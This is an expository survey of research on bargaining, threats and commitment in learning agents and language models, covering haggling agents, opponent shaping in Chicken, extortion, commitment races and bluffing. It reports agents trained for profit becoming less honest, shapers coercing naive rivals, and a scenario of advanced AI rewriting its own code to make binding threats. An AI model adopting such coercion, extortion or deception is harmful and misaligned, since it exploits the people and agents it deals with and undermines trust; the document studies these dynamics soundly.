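Earlier researchers ran cleaner comparisons with small neural networks that learned a game from scratch, without written instructions. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) used Pong, the video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A separate network controlled each paddle and learned from the screen image and its reward. A player that missed the ball always received −1. The researchers varied the reward for getting the ball past the opponent from +1, as in ordinary Pong, to −1, where both players lost a point whoever missed.

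The first version of the paper, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), gives these averages for the trained agents:

| Reward for scoring | Hits per rally | Frames before serving |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7 | 114 |
| 0 | 4 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 393 |

When scoring earned +1, the agents hit angled shots off the walls and served quickly. When it earned −1, they sometimes moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball straight across to each other indefinitely. They also stopped choosing to serve whenever scoring earned zero or less, since a new rally could not bring either of them a positive reward. An occasional random action then restarted the game after about 400 frames.

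The settings between 0 and −1 are the most relevant because they turn Pong into a mixed-motive game. Both players lose when the ball goes out, but the one who scores loses less. At −0.5, both would do best to keep the rally going forever, but rallies lasted only about six hits. Tampuu and colleagues explain that if the agents aren't skilled enough to keep the ball in play, each does better to compete for the smaller penalty. The agents did not act on their shared interest until the penalty for scoring was nearly as large as the penalty for missing.

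The jump between −0.5 and −0.75 may be less sharp than it looks, because the averages come from ten test games and a few very long rallies can dominate them. Pong also gives players no way to make threats, so the experiment tests competition in general, not brinkmanship.

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, used a game much closer to Deal or No Deal, in which two networks divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. They compared self-interested agents (λ = 0) with prosocial ones (λ = 1) and repeated the training 20 times from different random starting points. Some agents could see each other's offers, some could only exchange strings of symbols with no fixed meaning, and others had both channels or neither. The table shows the share of the highest possible total that pairs earned under three of these conditions.

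| | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 75% | 99% |
| Symbols and offers | 87% | 92% |
| No communication | 77% | 95% |

When self-interested agents could see each other's offers, they compromised. On a scale where 1 is the most an agent could earn, the first agent ended up with 0.24 less than it had asked for in its opening proposal, and the second with 0.18 less. When they could exchange only symbols, each tried to claim everything on every turn, and which of them got it varied at random. The agents had the same motives in both cases, so whether they compromised depended on the information available to them.

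The turn limit also mattered. In an early version, every negotiation was limited to ten turns, so the player who moved first could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer, which the other had to accept or get nothing. Waiting like this resembles brinkmanship because it brings both players closer to a shared loss. Cao and colleagues removed the advantage without changing the reward, by varying the limit at random between four and ten turns so that neither player knew when the game would end.

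Prosocial agents did well with each other but were easy to exploit. The researchers trained a single agent against a community of ten that included either one or five prosocial agents. When that agent was self-interested, it earned between 76% and 100% of its maximum possible payoff against the prosocial agents after training. Two self-interested agents that could see each other's offers each earned a little over half. A prosocial agent has little reason to resist exploitation because its reward counts a partner's point as much as its own.

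### Diplomacy without a winner

In *Welfare Diplomacy*, Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023) changed the scoring of Diplomacy, a much more complicated game. Their version ends after a fixed number of years and has no winner. Each winter, a player earns points equal to the number of supply centres it holds minus the number of armies and fleets it keeps. A player with six centres and two units earns four points that year. It would earn six if it disbanded both, but would then have no units to defend itself.

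Peace can be stable under these rules, but only if other players would punish aggression. Mukobi and colleagues proved that, on a simplified board with at least six players, equilibria exist in which everyone disarms early and the others would seize the centres of anyone who broke the peace. The earlier the players disarm, the more points they all collect, but the longer they must be able to deter an attack.

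The researchers gave language models the rules and told them to maximise their own points. When seven copies of GPT-4 played Welfare Diplomacy, they took unoccupied centres, soon began to disband their units and almost never tried to enter a rival's territory. In standard Diplomacy, the same model often tried to move into occupied provinces and proposed attacks on third parties, which it always described as defensive. Players also captured far more centres from one another in the standard game. *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (2026) used Welfare Diplomacy with a newer model, Google's Gemma 4, and its sample messages are similarly peaceful. In one, a player promises to keep its forces small for the sake of its citizens.

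Mukobi and colleagues did not train the models on the game, so no reward shaped this behaviour. The contrast shows that models respond to the description of winning in the rules and instructions, and training could have a different effect. Each condition had only five games, and even in standard Diplomacy GPT-4 fought much less than human players usually do.

A hostile player could exploit the peaceful agents for large gains. To test this, the researchers built an agent that at first played like the others. Once its rivals had ten or fewer units in total, or after three game years, it switched to a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play standard Diplomacy. After capturing more than ten centres, or when two years remained, it switched back, disarmed and collected its points.

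Even a single such agent benefited. The GPT-4 players kept disarming while a neighbour was attacking, failed to organise a joint defence and continued to attribute peaceful motives to the attacker. The researchers first tried prompting a language model to act as the attacker, but this worked much less well than the policy trained on the standard game. That policy helped the attacker only while the others remained peaceful. When all seven players used the same strategy, they did worse as a group than seven ordinary GPT-4 agents.

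## Does rewarding an agent's own profit lead to deadlock?

Haggling over a price is a harder test of an own-payoff reward than Deal or No Deal. There, players who value books and hats differently can both gain by swapping items, but a buyer and a seller who are settling only a price share just one interest, which is completing the sale. Suppose the buyer would pay up to $56 and the seller would accept anything above $23. Any price between these limits is better for both than no sale, but neither side knows the other's limit. An agent trained on its own profit therefore has reason to push hard, but also to stop before the other side walks away.

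### Learning to haggle

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues trained a buyer in this setting. The buyer and the seller both started as copies of the same Qwen3 model, and they haggled over real Amazon products for at most six rounds. Only the buyer learned. For a purchase, its reward was

reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

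This is the share of the bargaining room that the buyer captured. It is 1 if the buyer paid no more than the seller's cost and 0 if it spent its whole budget. Ending without a deal also earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1. For some products the seller's cost was above the buyer's budget, so the buyer's best option was to walk away.

In each iteration of training, the buyer negotiated for 64 products, eight times each. The algorithm compared the eight attempts at the same product and reinforced those that scored above their average. Over 60 iterations, the buyer's behaviour went through four phases:

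| Iterations | Opening offers | Deals |
|---|---|---|
| 0–12 | Fall sharply from close to the budget | Reward rises as prices fall |
| 12–20 | Reach a low point | Fewest of the whole run |
| 20–30 | Rise slightly | Recover |
| 30–60 | Fall again | Stay near 90% |

The second phase was a deadlock. The buyer made very low offers, the seller kept refusing, and conversations dragged on. The average reward stopped rising because many rewards of zero offset a few excellent purchases.

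The buyer got out of this deadlock because it was unprofitable. Suppose a tough buyer captures 90% of the room but closes only a third of its deals, while a moderate one captures 60% and closes nine in ten. Their average rewards are 0.30 and 0.54, so training favours the moderate buyer. The same deadlock could have been worthwhile if the buyer had been rewarded for its lead over the seller (λ = −1). The tough buyer would then lead by 0.8 in each deal and average 0.27, while the moderate one would lead by 0.2 and average 0.18.

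Liu, Chen and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. In their sample dialogues about a bottle of cologne, the buyer had a budget of $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The untrained buyer opened at $50 and then offered the full $56, for a reward of 0. The trained buyer offered $10, then $25, then $30, and told the seller it could go no higher. The seller accepted, and the buyer received a reward of 0.79.

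But this seller conceded easily. It answered the $10 offer by naming $30 as its minimum, then asked for $35, then accepted $30. A buyer that practises against the same seller for about 30,000 negotiations may also learn how low that particular seller will go, and we can't tell this apart from a general skill at persuasion by reading the dialogues.

### Who pays for the lost deals

Tests with other sellers help separate the two. The researchers tried the trained buyer on 128 new products and compared it with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the strongest of the untrained buyers. In three of the tests, they instructed the Qwen3 seller to beg, insult the buyer or refuse almost every offer. The table shows how often each buyer reached a deal.

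| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, as in training | 92.0% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3, begging | 76.6% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3, insulting | 73.2% | 63.7% |
| Qwen3, unyielding | 40.0% | 6.6% |

With the familiar seller, the trained buyer earned an average reward of 0.766, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4, and made about as many deals. Its extra profit came out of the seller's share and did not reduce the total. With GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer still earned more than twice as much as the GPT-5.4 buyer (0.408 against 0.182), but it lost one deal in four instead of about one in twelve.

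Those lost deals would have benefited both sides. A change in price only moves money between buyer and seller, so the pair wastes the bargaining room only when a deal fails. The trained buyer took more while the pair got less in total, so the seller lost more than the buyer gained. A company choosing between these two buyers would still pick the trained one, because the company wouldn't bear the seller's loss.

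The result with the unyielding seller, however, suggests that the trained buyer is a hard bargainer but not a brinkman in the full sense. An agent that had learned only to hold its position would have done badly against this seller, but the trained buyer closed six times as many deals as GPT-5.4. Its average reward was only 0.117, so it settled for much less than usual and seems to have learned to concede when the seller would not.

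### Firm openings without deadlock

Taking a large share doesn't have to mean losing deals. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, ran a tournament in which five models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. The 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 products, which made 15,000 negotiations. For 400 of the products, some price would have suited both sides. The results for those 400 were:

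| | Share as buyer | Deals as buyer | Share as seller | Deals as seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 98% | 77% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35% | 94% | 50% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 94% | 58% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 86% | 58% | 95% |

The shares count only completed deals. In both roles, o3 had the largest share and the most deals. As a seller, it opened at about three times its cost, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin per round. With a cost of $100, a seller following this pattern would ask for $304, then about $192, then about $141. The high opening allows for a high price if the buyer will pay it, and the quick concessions keep other buyers negotiating.

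Conceding quickly did not help Gemini 2.5 Flash as a buyer. It opened with modest demands, then gave up 67% of its remaining margin per round, faster than any other model, and ended up with the smallest share and the fewest deals. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which conceded most slowly as a seller, also closed the fewest deals in its role, although its share was the second largest.

These are correlations across five models that differ in much more than bargaining style. All five also received the same written advice, which included opening aggressively and making smaller and smaller concessions. The tournament therefore can't establish that o3's style caused its success.

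However, training can produce a similar pattern. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models to negotiate contracts with seven to ten terms as the seller, and scored each contract from 0 (the worst possible for the seller) to 1 (the best). Before training, the models rarely named any terms in their first message. After training at the higher of two learning rates, the two largest models usually opened with a detailed proposal worth about 0.75 to themselves, then settled for about 0.13 less.

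### Would hard bargainers survive among their own kind?

An agent can earn a high tournament average just by exploiting weak entrants. Extortioners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, earn little from one another. One check is to treat the choice of agent as a move in a larger game and find that game's Nash equilibria. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues used this method in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* to study language models that divide a set of items. They estimated the payoffs by having the models negotiate, then judged the equilibria on measures including total welfare and whether either side would envy the other's share.

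The same method works on Bergemann and colleagues' tournament results if an agent's payoff is its share multiplied by its deal rate. o3 is the most profitable seller whichever of the five models is buying. When o3 is selling, o3 is also the most profitable buyer, with a payoff of 0.32, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 0.28. The only equilibrium is therefore o3 selling to o3.

That pair reached a deal in 99.3% of its negotiations, the highest rate of all 25 pairings, and the seller took 68% of the bargaining room. So in this pool, hard bargaining survives competition and two hard bargainers rarely deadlock. But nobody had trained these agents on the game, so the calculation doesn't show how they would bargain after learning against each other.

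### Learning to close instead

Bergemann and colleagues also trained two smaller Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and found almost the reverse of the four-phase pattern. The models first learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then trained by reinforcement learning against a fixed GPT-4.1. The table tracks the larger model's negotiations with GPT-4.1. The average gain is the deal rate multiplied by the share.

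| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deals as seller | 97% | 49% | 99% |
| Share as seller | 39% | 58% | 40% |
| Average gain as seller | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Deals as buyer | 97% | 72% | 96% |
| Share as buyer | 23% | 45% | 22% |
| Average gain as buyer | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.21 |

Imitation made the model hold out for better terms, and as a seller it lost half of its worthwhile deals as a result. Reinforcement learning made it close deals again. As a seller, it gave up some of its share to recover the lost deals, which raised its average gain from 0.29 to 0.40, so a reward for profit would favour the change.

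Bergemann and colleagues attribute the shift to their reward, which had a maximum of 2.5 points. One point depended on the share of the bargaining room the agent captured. On this part, the agent earned 0 both for walking away and for accepting a price below its own limit, so a bad deal was never worse than leaving. The smaller model's behaviour fits this explanation. When it was selling to o3-mini, another OpenAI model, and no price could suit both sides, it accepted a losing price in 0.25% of negotiations after imitation and in 6.5% after reinforcement learning.

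This can't be the whole explanation, because the average gain rose in only one of four cases. The larger model's gain fell from 0.32 to 0.21 as a buyer. The smaller model's fell from 0.35 to 0.14 as a buyer and from 0.43 to 0.25 as a seller. An algorithm that successfully maximised profit would have kept more of the selectivity.

The other 1.5 points may account for some of the difference. One point was for commands that the software could read and run, and half a point was for consistent offers. An agent that accepted worse terms than it had earlier rejected lost 0.25 points, which equals the value of a quarter of the bargaining room. An agent that takes the first offer can't incur this penalty, because it hasn't rejected any earlier terms.

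The effect of a profit reward also depends on how the agent bargains at the start. The reward can push an agent that concedes too much towards firmness, and one that rejects too many deals towards compromise. Liu and Chen's buyer began by offering nearly its whole budget, so it had a lot to gain from toughness. Untrained sellers can concede just as readily. In an example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), an untrained seller with a cost of $18.75 accepted $19 from one buyer without approaching another who could have paid $40.11. The 14-billion-parameter seller had the opposite problem when it began reinforcement learning, because it had just learned to turn down half of its good deals.

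### Making failure worse than a bad deal

In both these projects, a failed negotiation earned nothing. Tabacof and Joglekar gave their sellers −0.3 for ending without a deal, worse than the worst possible contract. Suppose a seller can have a contract worth 0.5 now or hold out for one worth 0.7. If failure earns 0, holding out is worthwhile when it succeeds more than 71% of the time (0.5/0.7). If failure earns −0.3, it has to succeed more than 80% of the time (0.8/1.0).

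The smallest model became a tougher negotiator despite the penalty. At the lower learning rate, its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, while its average score per deal rose from 0.469 to 0.496. Its overall score, including penalties, hardly changed, going from 0.422 to 0.424. Without the penalty, the same behaviour would have raised the score by about 0.01. This is a small change in a single training run, so it is weak evidence about how large a penalty would be needed to prevent the toughening.

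### When both sides learn

In all three training projects, the agent learned against an opponent that stayed the same, so its task was to find out how far it could push that opponent. When the opponent learns too, each side's toughness changes what is profitable for the other, and an agent can no longer assume that the other will eventually give way.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer, as a seller, or in both roles at once, and rewarded it for its own profit. In each round, the buyer and seller exchange messages and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If they run out of rounds without trading, both get nothing.

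The last round of this game can be a form of Chicken. Suppose the seller's limit is $1 and the buyer's is $2, and each considers only two prices, $1.20 and $1.80. The seller holds by asking for $1.80, and the buyer holds by bidding $1.20. Their profits, with the seller's first, are:

| | Buyer yields (bids $1.80) | Buyer holds (bids $1.20) |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller yields (asks $1.20)** | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.80 |
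| **Seller holds (asks $1.80)** | 0.80, 0.20 | 0, 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, each side holds 60% of the time and 36% of negotiations fail. The failure rate is high because a failed sale, unlike a car crash, costs the players only the profit they would have made. Two agents that each pursue only their own profit can therefore deadlock often, even if they play perfectly.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues report that training the buyer and seller together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller, with lower total welfare than the untrained agents had achieved. In these scenarios the buyer's limit was always above the seller's, so a deal was always possible, and the price did not affect total welfare. The lost welfare must therefore have come from failed negotiations. They also found that training for profit made the agents less honest.

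This is the most direct evidence that rewarding agents for their own payoff can produce impasse when both sides learn, though it comes from one small model. In Liao and colleagues' self-play, by contrast, the same kind of reward mainly taught GPT-3.5 to finish a negotiation properly. Newer off-the-shelf models can already do that. The five that Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested reached a deal in at least 97.5% of negotiations, so training can improve little except the agent's own share.

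## Do learning agents gain by committing first?

When two agents learn by playing each other, they can end in deadlock, as the buyers and sellers trained together sometimes did, or one can learn to yield every time. In Chicken, the agent that first settles on holding course does better, because its rival's best reply is then to yield. Each agent therefore has a reason to hold course early, and if both do, they crash.

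### Two naive learners

A naive learner improves its own reward and treats its rival as a fixed part of the environment. In the original Chicken table, holding earns 1 − 8q points more than yielding if the rival holds with probability q. A naive learner therefore learns to hold more often when q is below 1/8 and less often when q is above 1/8.

Suppose agent A starts by holding 30% of the time and agent B 20%. Each agent changes its probability of holding by 5 percentage points for each point of difference between the two moves.

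| Learning step | A holds | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 13% |
| 2 | 27% | 7% |
| 3 | 29% | 1% |
| 4 | 33% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 0% |

Both agents hold too often at first, so both start to hold less. B's rate falls faster because A holds more often than B does. Once B holds less than one time in eight, A does better by holding, so A starts to hold more while B keeps yielding more. Even if both agents always held, each could gain 7 points by yielding, so both would start to yield more and mutual holding would not last.

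Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, simulated a game between agents that could predict each other's moves. Each agent got 30 if both yielded and −30 if both held. If only one held, it got 40 and the other got 0. When two naive learners played, one ended up always holding and the other always yielding, without either trying to intimidate the other. Small differences in their starting settings decided which one held. Their average payoff was 20, compared with 30 if both had yielded.

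### Teaching a rival to yield

An agent that knew its rival was a naive learner could take the better role on purpose, by holding until the rival learned to yield. This is a form of opponent shaping, which is learning that takes into account how one's own actions change what the other player learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced an early method, known as LOLA. Its update is:

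change in θ₁ = δ × ∂V₁/∂θ₁ + δη × ∂V₁/∂θ₂ × ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the policy settings of the agent and its rival, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected payoffs. The first part is the naive learner's update, which moves the agent's settings in the direction that raises its own payoff, with a step size of δ. The second part is the shaping term. Its first factor, ∂V₁/∂θ₂, is how much the agent gains or loses when the rival's policy changes. Its second factor, ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂, is how much a change in the agent's policy alters the rival's next learning step. The agent assumes that its rival will use a step size of η.

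In the simplest version of Chicken, each agent has only one setting, its probability of holding. If these are p for the agent and q for its rival, the update becomes:

change in p = δ × [(1 − 8q) + η × (2 + 8p) × 8]

The agent's payoff falls by 2 + 8p points as the rival holds more, and the rival's incentive to hold falls by 8 points as the agent holds more. The shaping part is always positive, so it favours holding.

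If η is 0.1 and both agents start by holding half the time, the number in brackets is −3 for a naive learner, so the learner holds less. For a LOLA agent, the shaping part adds 4.8, for a total of 1.8, so the agent holds more. A naive rival holds less and less until it always yields.

If the rival also uses LOLA, both agents hold more often. Even when both always hold, the total is −7 + 8 = 1, so neither backs off. Each predicts that the other will go from holding 100% of the time to 30% in the next step, but neither does, because both make the same prediction. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they assume they can shape a naive opponent without having to adapt to being shaped themselves.

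This problem gets worse as the crash payoff falls. With a crash payoff of −6, two LOLA agents that always hold will keep holding if η is above about 0.09. With a payoff of −98, the threshold is about 0.01. A worse crash gives the rival a stronger reason to yield, and a LOLA agent relies on the rival yielding.

### What happens when both sides shape

Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, tested LOLA in a repeated game of Chicken. If one player yielded, it lost 1 point and its rival gained 1. If both yielded, each scored 0, and if neither did, they crashed and each lost 100. The researchers also tested their own method, M-FOS, which treats the rival's whole course of learning as one long game. An M-FOS agent chooses a new policy before each of the rival's updates and learns to maximise its total reward over 100 updates. It can therefore accept early losses to gain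 more later, and it doesn't need to know the rival's learning rule.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's score | Second agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | Naive | 0.94 | −0.97 |
| M-FOS | Naive | 0.97 | −1.03 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −85.96 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.94 | 0.87 |
| M-FOS, choosing its starting policy | LOLA | 0.50 | −1.50 |

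Both methods forced the naive learner to yield almost every time. When two LOLA agents met, however, they crashed in about 86% of rounds. (The two scores add up to zero in any round without a crash, so the size of the joint loss gives the share of crashes.)

The choice between a naive learner and LOLA is therefore another game of Chicken. A developer who expects the other side to use a naive learner does better with LOLA, which earns 0.94 instead of 0. If the other side uses LOLA, a naive learner does far better, earning −0.97 instead of −85.96.

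The last two rows are the clearest evidence that agents gain by acting first. When M-FOS started from a random policy, as it normally did, LOLA began holding after its first update and M-FOS mostly gave way. When Lu and colleagues also let M-FOS choose its starting policy, it could influence LOLA before that first update and came out ahead. This was riskier, with about one round in 200 now ending in a crash.

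M-FOS agents hardly ever crashed when they played each other. In training, they faced mostly naive learners at first, then gradually more M-FOS agents. So agents that can coerce naive learners don't always end in disaster when they meet each other.

M-FOS also learned extortion in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual cooperation scored −1 and mutual defection −2. Against an agent that always played the best reply to M-FOS's next policy, it learned something close to the extortion strategies of Press and Dyson and averaged −0.71. It did better against a naive learner, averaging −0.51 while the learner averaged −2.14. M-FOS first copied the learner's moves until the learner cooperated, then alternated between extortion and outright defection, and the learner adjusted too slowly to avoid being exploited.

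Whether two shapers crash also depends on details of the method. Hutter found that two LOLA agents crashed if they assumed large learning steps and used a first-order approximation like the one in the formula above. Under this approximation, the benefit of the rival's retreat grows in proportion to the assumed step, even though a rival can do no more than yield every time. With an exact calculation, usually only one agent yielded, though at some intermediate values of η mutual yielding was the most common outcome.

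Looking further ahead did not always help either. In the exact version, an agent that assumed its rival's steps were three times their true size averaged 33, while a rival that assumed the correct size averaged 9.8. When the agent assumed ten times the true size, it averaged 0 and the same kind of rival got 40.

### Language models that shape

LOLA and M-FOS used small policies designed for simple games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the approach to a language model, Google's two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Two copies played 20-round games, giving each move as a single letter. The naive copy saw the result of the previous round and updated after every game. The other copy, the shaper, also saw a running count of outcomes from earlier games. It updated only after five games, using its total reward from all five, so it could learn that a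 sacrifice in the first game was worthwhile if its rival gave way in the next four.

In Chicken, each player got 2 if both yielded and −5 if they crashed. If only one held, it got 3 and its rival got 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 4 and its rival got 0. The table shows the average reward per round after training.

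| | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its naive rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |

Two naive learners in Chicken averaged 2 because in each run one held and the other yielded, as in Hutter's simulations. A shaper reliably got the better role. Early in training, it began to hold much more often, and its rival learned to yield.

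The two results have different explanations. In Chicken, yielding is the best reply to an agent that refuses to yield, so the naive learner was responding sensibly to pressure. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the naive learner could have earned at least 1 per round by always defecting. It scored 0.10 because the shaper had led it into a mistake that no threat could have forced on a competent player.

The shaper had more information than its rival, which might have explained its success. To check, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive learners a count of the earlier rounds in the current game. In Chicken, that learner got the better role in 80% of runs. But they then changed the letters its rival used for the two moves, which made the rival hold more often at the start, and the better-informed learner lost every time. The shaper still beat this rival. It also averaged at least 2.95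 against rivals that began by yielding about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

These results come from a shaper playing against a naive learner. It would take a separate test to find out whether two language models trained this way would crash like two LOLA agents or avoid crashing like two M-FOS agents. The models also had no way to talk, so they couldn't warn each other or negotiate.

### Refusing at one's own expense

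Training can make a threat believable even when carrying it out would hurt the agent making it. An agent that has learned to refuse bad offers may refuse them even when accepting would give it a higher reward, and its rival can learn this from experience.

In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chang (2020) trained two networks to divide several goods, one making offers and the other deciding whether to accept. At first the accepting network accepted whatever it was offered. After about 1,600 rounds of training, it started letting some negotiations fail, which gave both sides a payoff of −1. The other network then made fairer offers. Chang calls this a non-credible threat, meaning one that a perfectly rational agent would not carry out. It also resembles Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance", because the accepting network refused only some of the time.

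Hutter's analysis of a simpler game shows how such refusals can pay off. A proposer has $10 and offers a responder either $5 or $2, keeping the rest. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. Once the responder refuses more than three-eighths of the $2 offers, the proposer does better by offering $5. A naive responder never learns to refuse, because $2 is always better than nothing. A LOLA responder sometimes learns to, because it accounts for how its refusals will teach the proposer to make fairer offers.

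Chang's networks had no shaping term, so it is less clear why one learned to refuse. It may have been waiting for a better offer and missed the deadline, a mistake Chang saw in games against other opponents. If so, the first refusals were accidents, and they worked as threats only because the other network adjusted to them. They also made the outcome fairer, unlike the coercion in Chicken.

### Giving one's own agent the wrong goal

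An owner can also make an agent tougher by misinforming it. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) studied people who tell a learning agent what they want and then leave it to play repeatedly against other people's agents. They proved that owners can often gain by misstating what they want, even though the agents act on their behalf.

In one of their examples, two firms each have a unit cost of 1/2 and choose how much to produce, and the price is 1 minus their total output. Each firm's agent learns the best output for the cost its owner reports. The table scales profits so that each firm earns 100 when both owners report their true cost.

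| Reported costs | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both report 1/2 | 100 | 100 |
| First reports 3/8, second 1/2 | 112.5 | 56 |
| Both report 2/5 | 72 | 72 |

An agent told that its costs are lower than they are produces more than it should. The rival's agent responds by producing less, and the first firm gains more from that cut than it loses by overproducing. The lie gives the owner the advantage of moving first, because the rival's agent has to adapt to a policy that won't change. In the last row, each owner has chosen the best lie given the other's, and both are worse off than if neither had lied.

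Kolumbus and Nisan also proved a more general result for games that players can solve by repeatedly ruling out moves that are always worse. In these games, a player who would do better by moving first than in the ordinary equilibrium gains by misreporting, provided the agent accepts a wide enough range of reports. Misreporting doesn't have to be harmful, since in one of their examples both owners end up better off.

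This theorem doesn't cover Chicken, because Chicken has more than one equilibrium, but the same trick works there. If an owner tells an agent that a crash is worth 2 points instead of −6, the agent will always hold, because it believes holding earns more whatever the rival does. A rival agent with accurate information learns to yield, so the first owner gets 4. If both owners lie, the agents crash and both owners get −6.

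A reward with λ below −0.7 has the same effect, because it also makes holding the better move in every case. Developers may therefore want to reward an agent for beating its rival even if they care only about their own payoff.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could face this incentive on a much larger scale. His argument concerns "consequentialists", agents that choose only by expected consequences and don't care how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will itself give in to a credible threat unless it is worried about its reputation. When two of them meet, the first to bind itself wins, like a driver in Chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window.

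Committing first here means committing before learning of the other agent's commitment, whichever was made earlier. An agent that fails to do so loses the race, so it has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little about the other side. Two agents may therefore bind themselves to incompatible demands without knowing it.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying differently. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have obtained. Suppose they are dividing 10 units, and one system can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives them 5 each, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives that system about 3.3 and the other about 6.7. If each insists on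 the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 11.7 units, and each sees the other as a bully.

The experiments support parts of this argument. Agents that held early forced naive learners to yield, M-FOS did better against LOLA when it could act sooner, and two LOLA agents crashed. But none of these agents had made a binding commitment, since each could change its policy at the next update. The naive learners also yielded because they had learned from bad results, not because they foresaw them as Kokotajlo's agents do.

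Hutter's simulations come closer, since the agents could predict each other. In one pairing, the winner learned to hold firm regardless of what it predicted the rival would do. This resembles throwing away the steering wheel, although further training could still have changed the policy. None of these agents had to decide whether to commit now or learn more first, which is the choice that creates the race.

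One objection is that an intelligent system would see the danger and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early may make it act before it has thought the problem through. Another objection is that brutal threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that an AI system could bind itself by altering its own code, might be harder to retaliate against, and might care less about its reputation. A third is that a system foolish enough to rush into commitments would be too foolish to be dangerous, and he replies only that he hopes so. He says he holds his claims weakly and is not certain that the problem is big.

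A waiting period before commitments become binding might help, because each side could see the other's commitment and withdraw its own if the two clashed. But each would still prefer that the other withdraw, so the waiting period could become another game of Chicken.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a reply from April 2025, is more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI). It originally argued that an agent can resist another's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the other agent. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and retreated to the narrower claim that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from escalating into disaster.

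## Does training to win teach agents to bluff?

The agents that made their rivals yield in Chicken did so by holding. An agent that can talk might get the same result at less risk by bluffing about its intentions, saying it will hold while planning to yield if its rival doesn't. Agents can also bluff about private information, such as their cards or the lowest price they would accept. Researchers have found both kinds of bluff in artificial agents, but a reward for winning is only one possible cause.

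### Why good poker players bluff

Suppose there is 1 chip in the pot. One player is equally likely to have a hand that is sure to win or one that is sure to lose, and only that player knows which. They may bet 1 more chip. The opponent can then fold, giving up the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the player with the better hand takes everything.

If the player bets only with winning hands, the opponent should fold every time. The player then wins the pot half the time, for an average of 0.5 chips. If the player also bets with half of the losing hands, one bet in three is a bluff. An opponent who calls then gains 2 chips one time in three and loses 1 chip two times in three, for an average of zero, the same as folding. The player's average rises to 0.75 chips, whether the opponent calls or folds.

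Bluffing is part of optimal play in poker, so an algorithm that learns to play well will learn to bluff, even without malice. Pluribus, a poker program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, bluffed human players into folding. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) count this as deception, which they define as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Their definition doesn't require the program to have beliefs or desires of its own.

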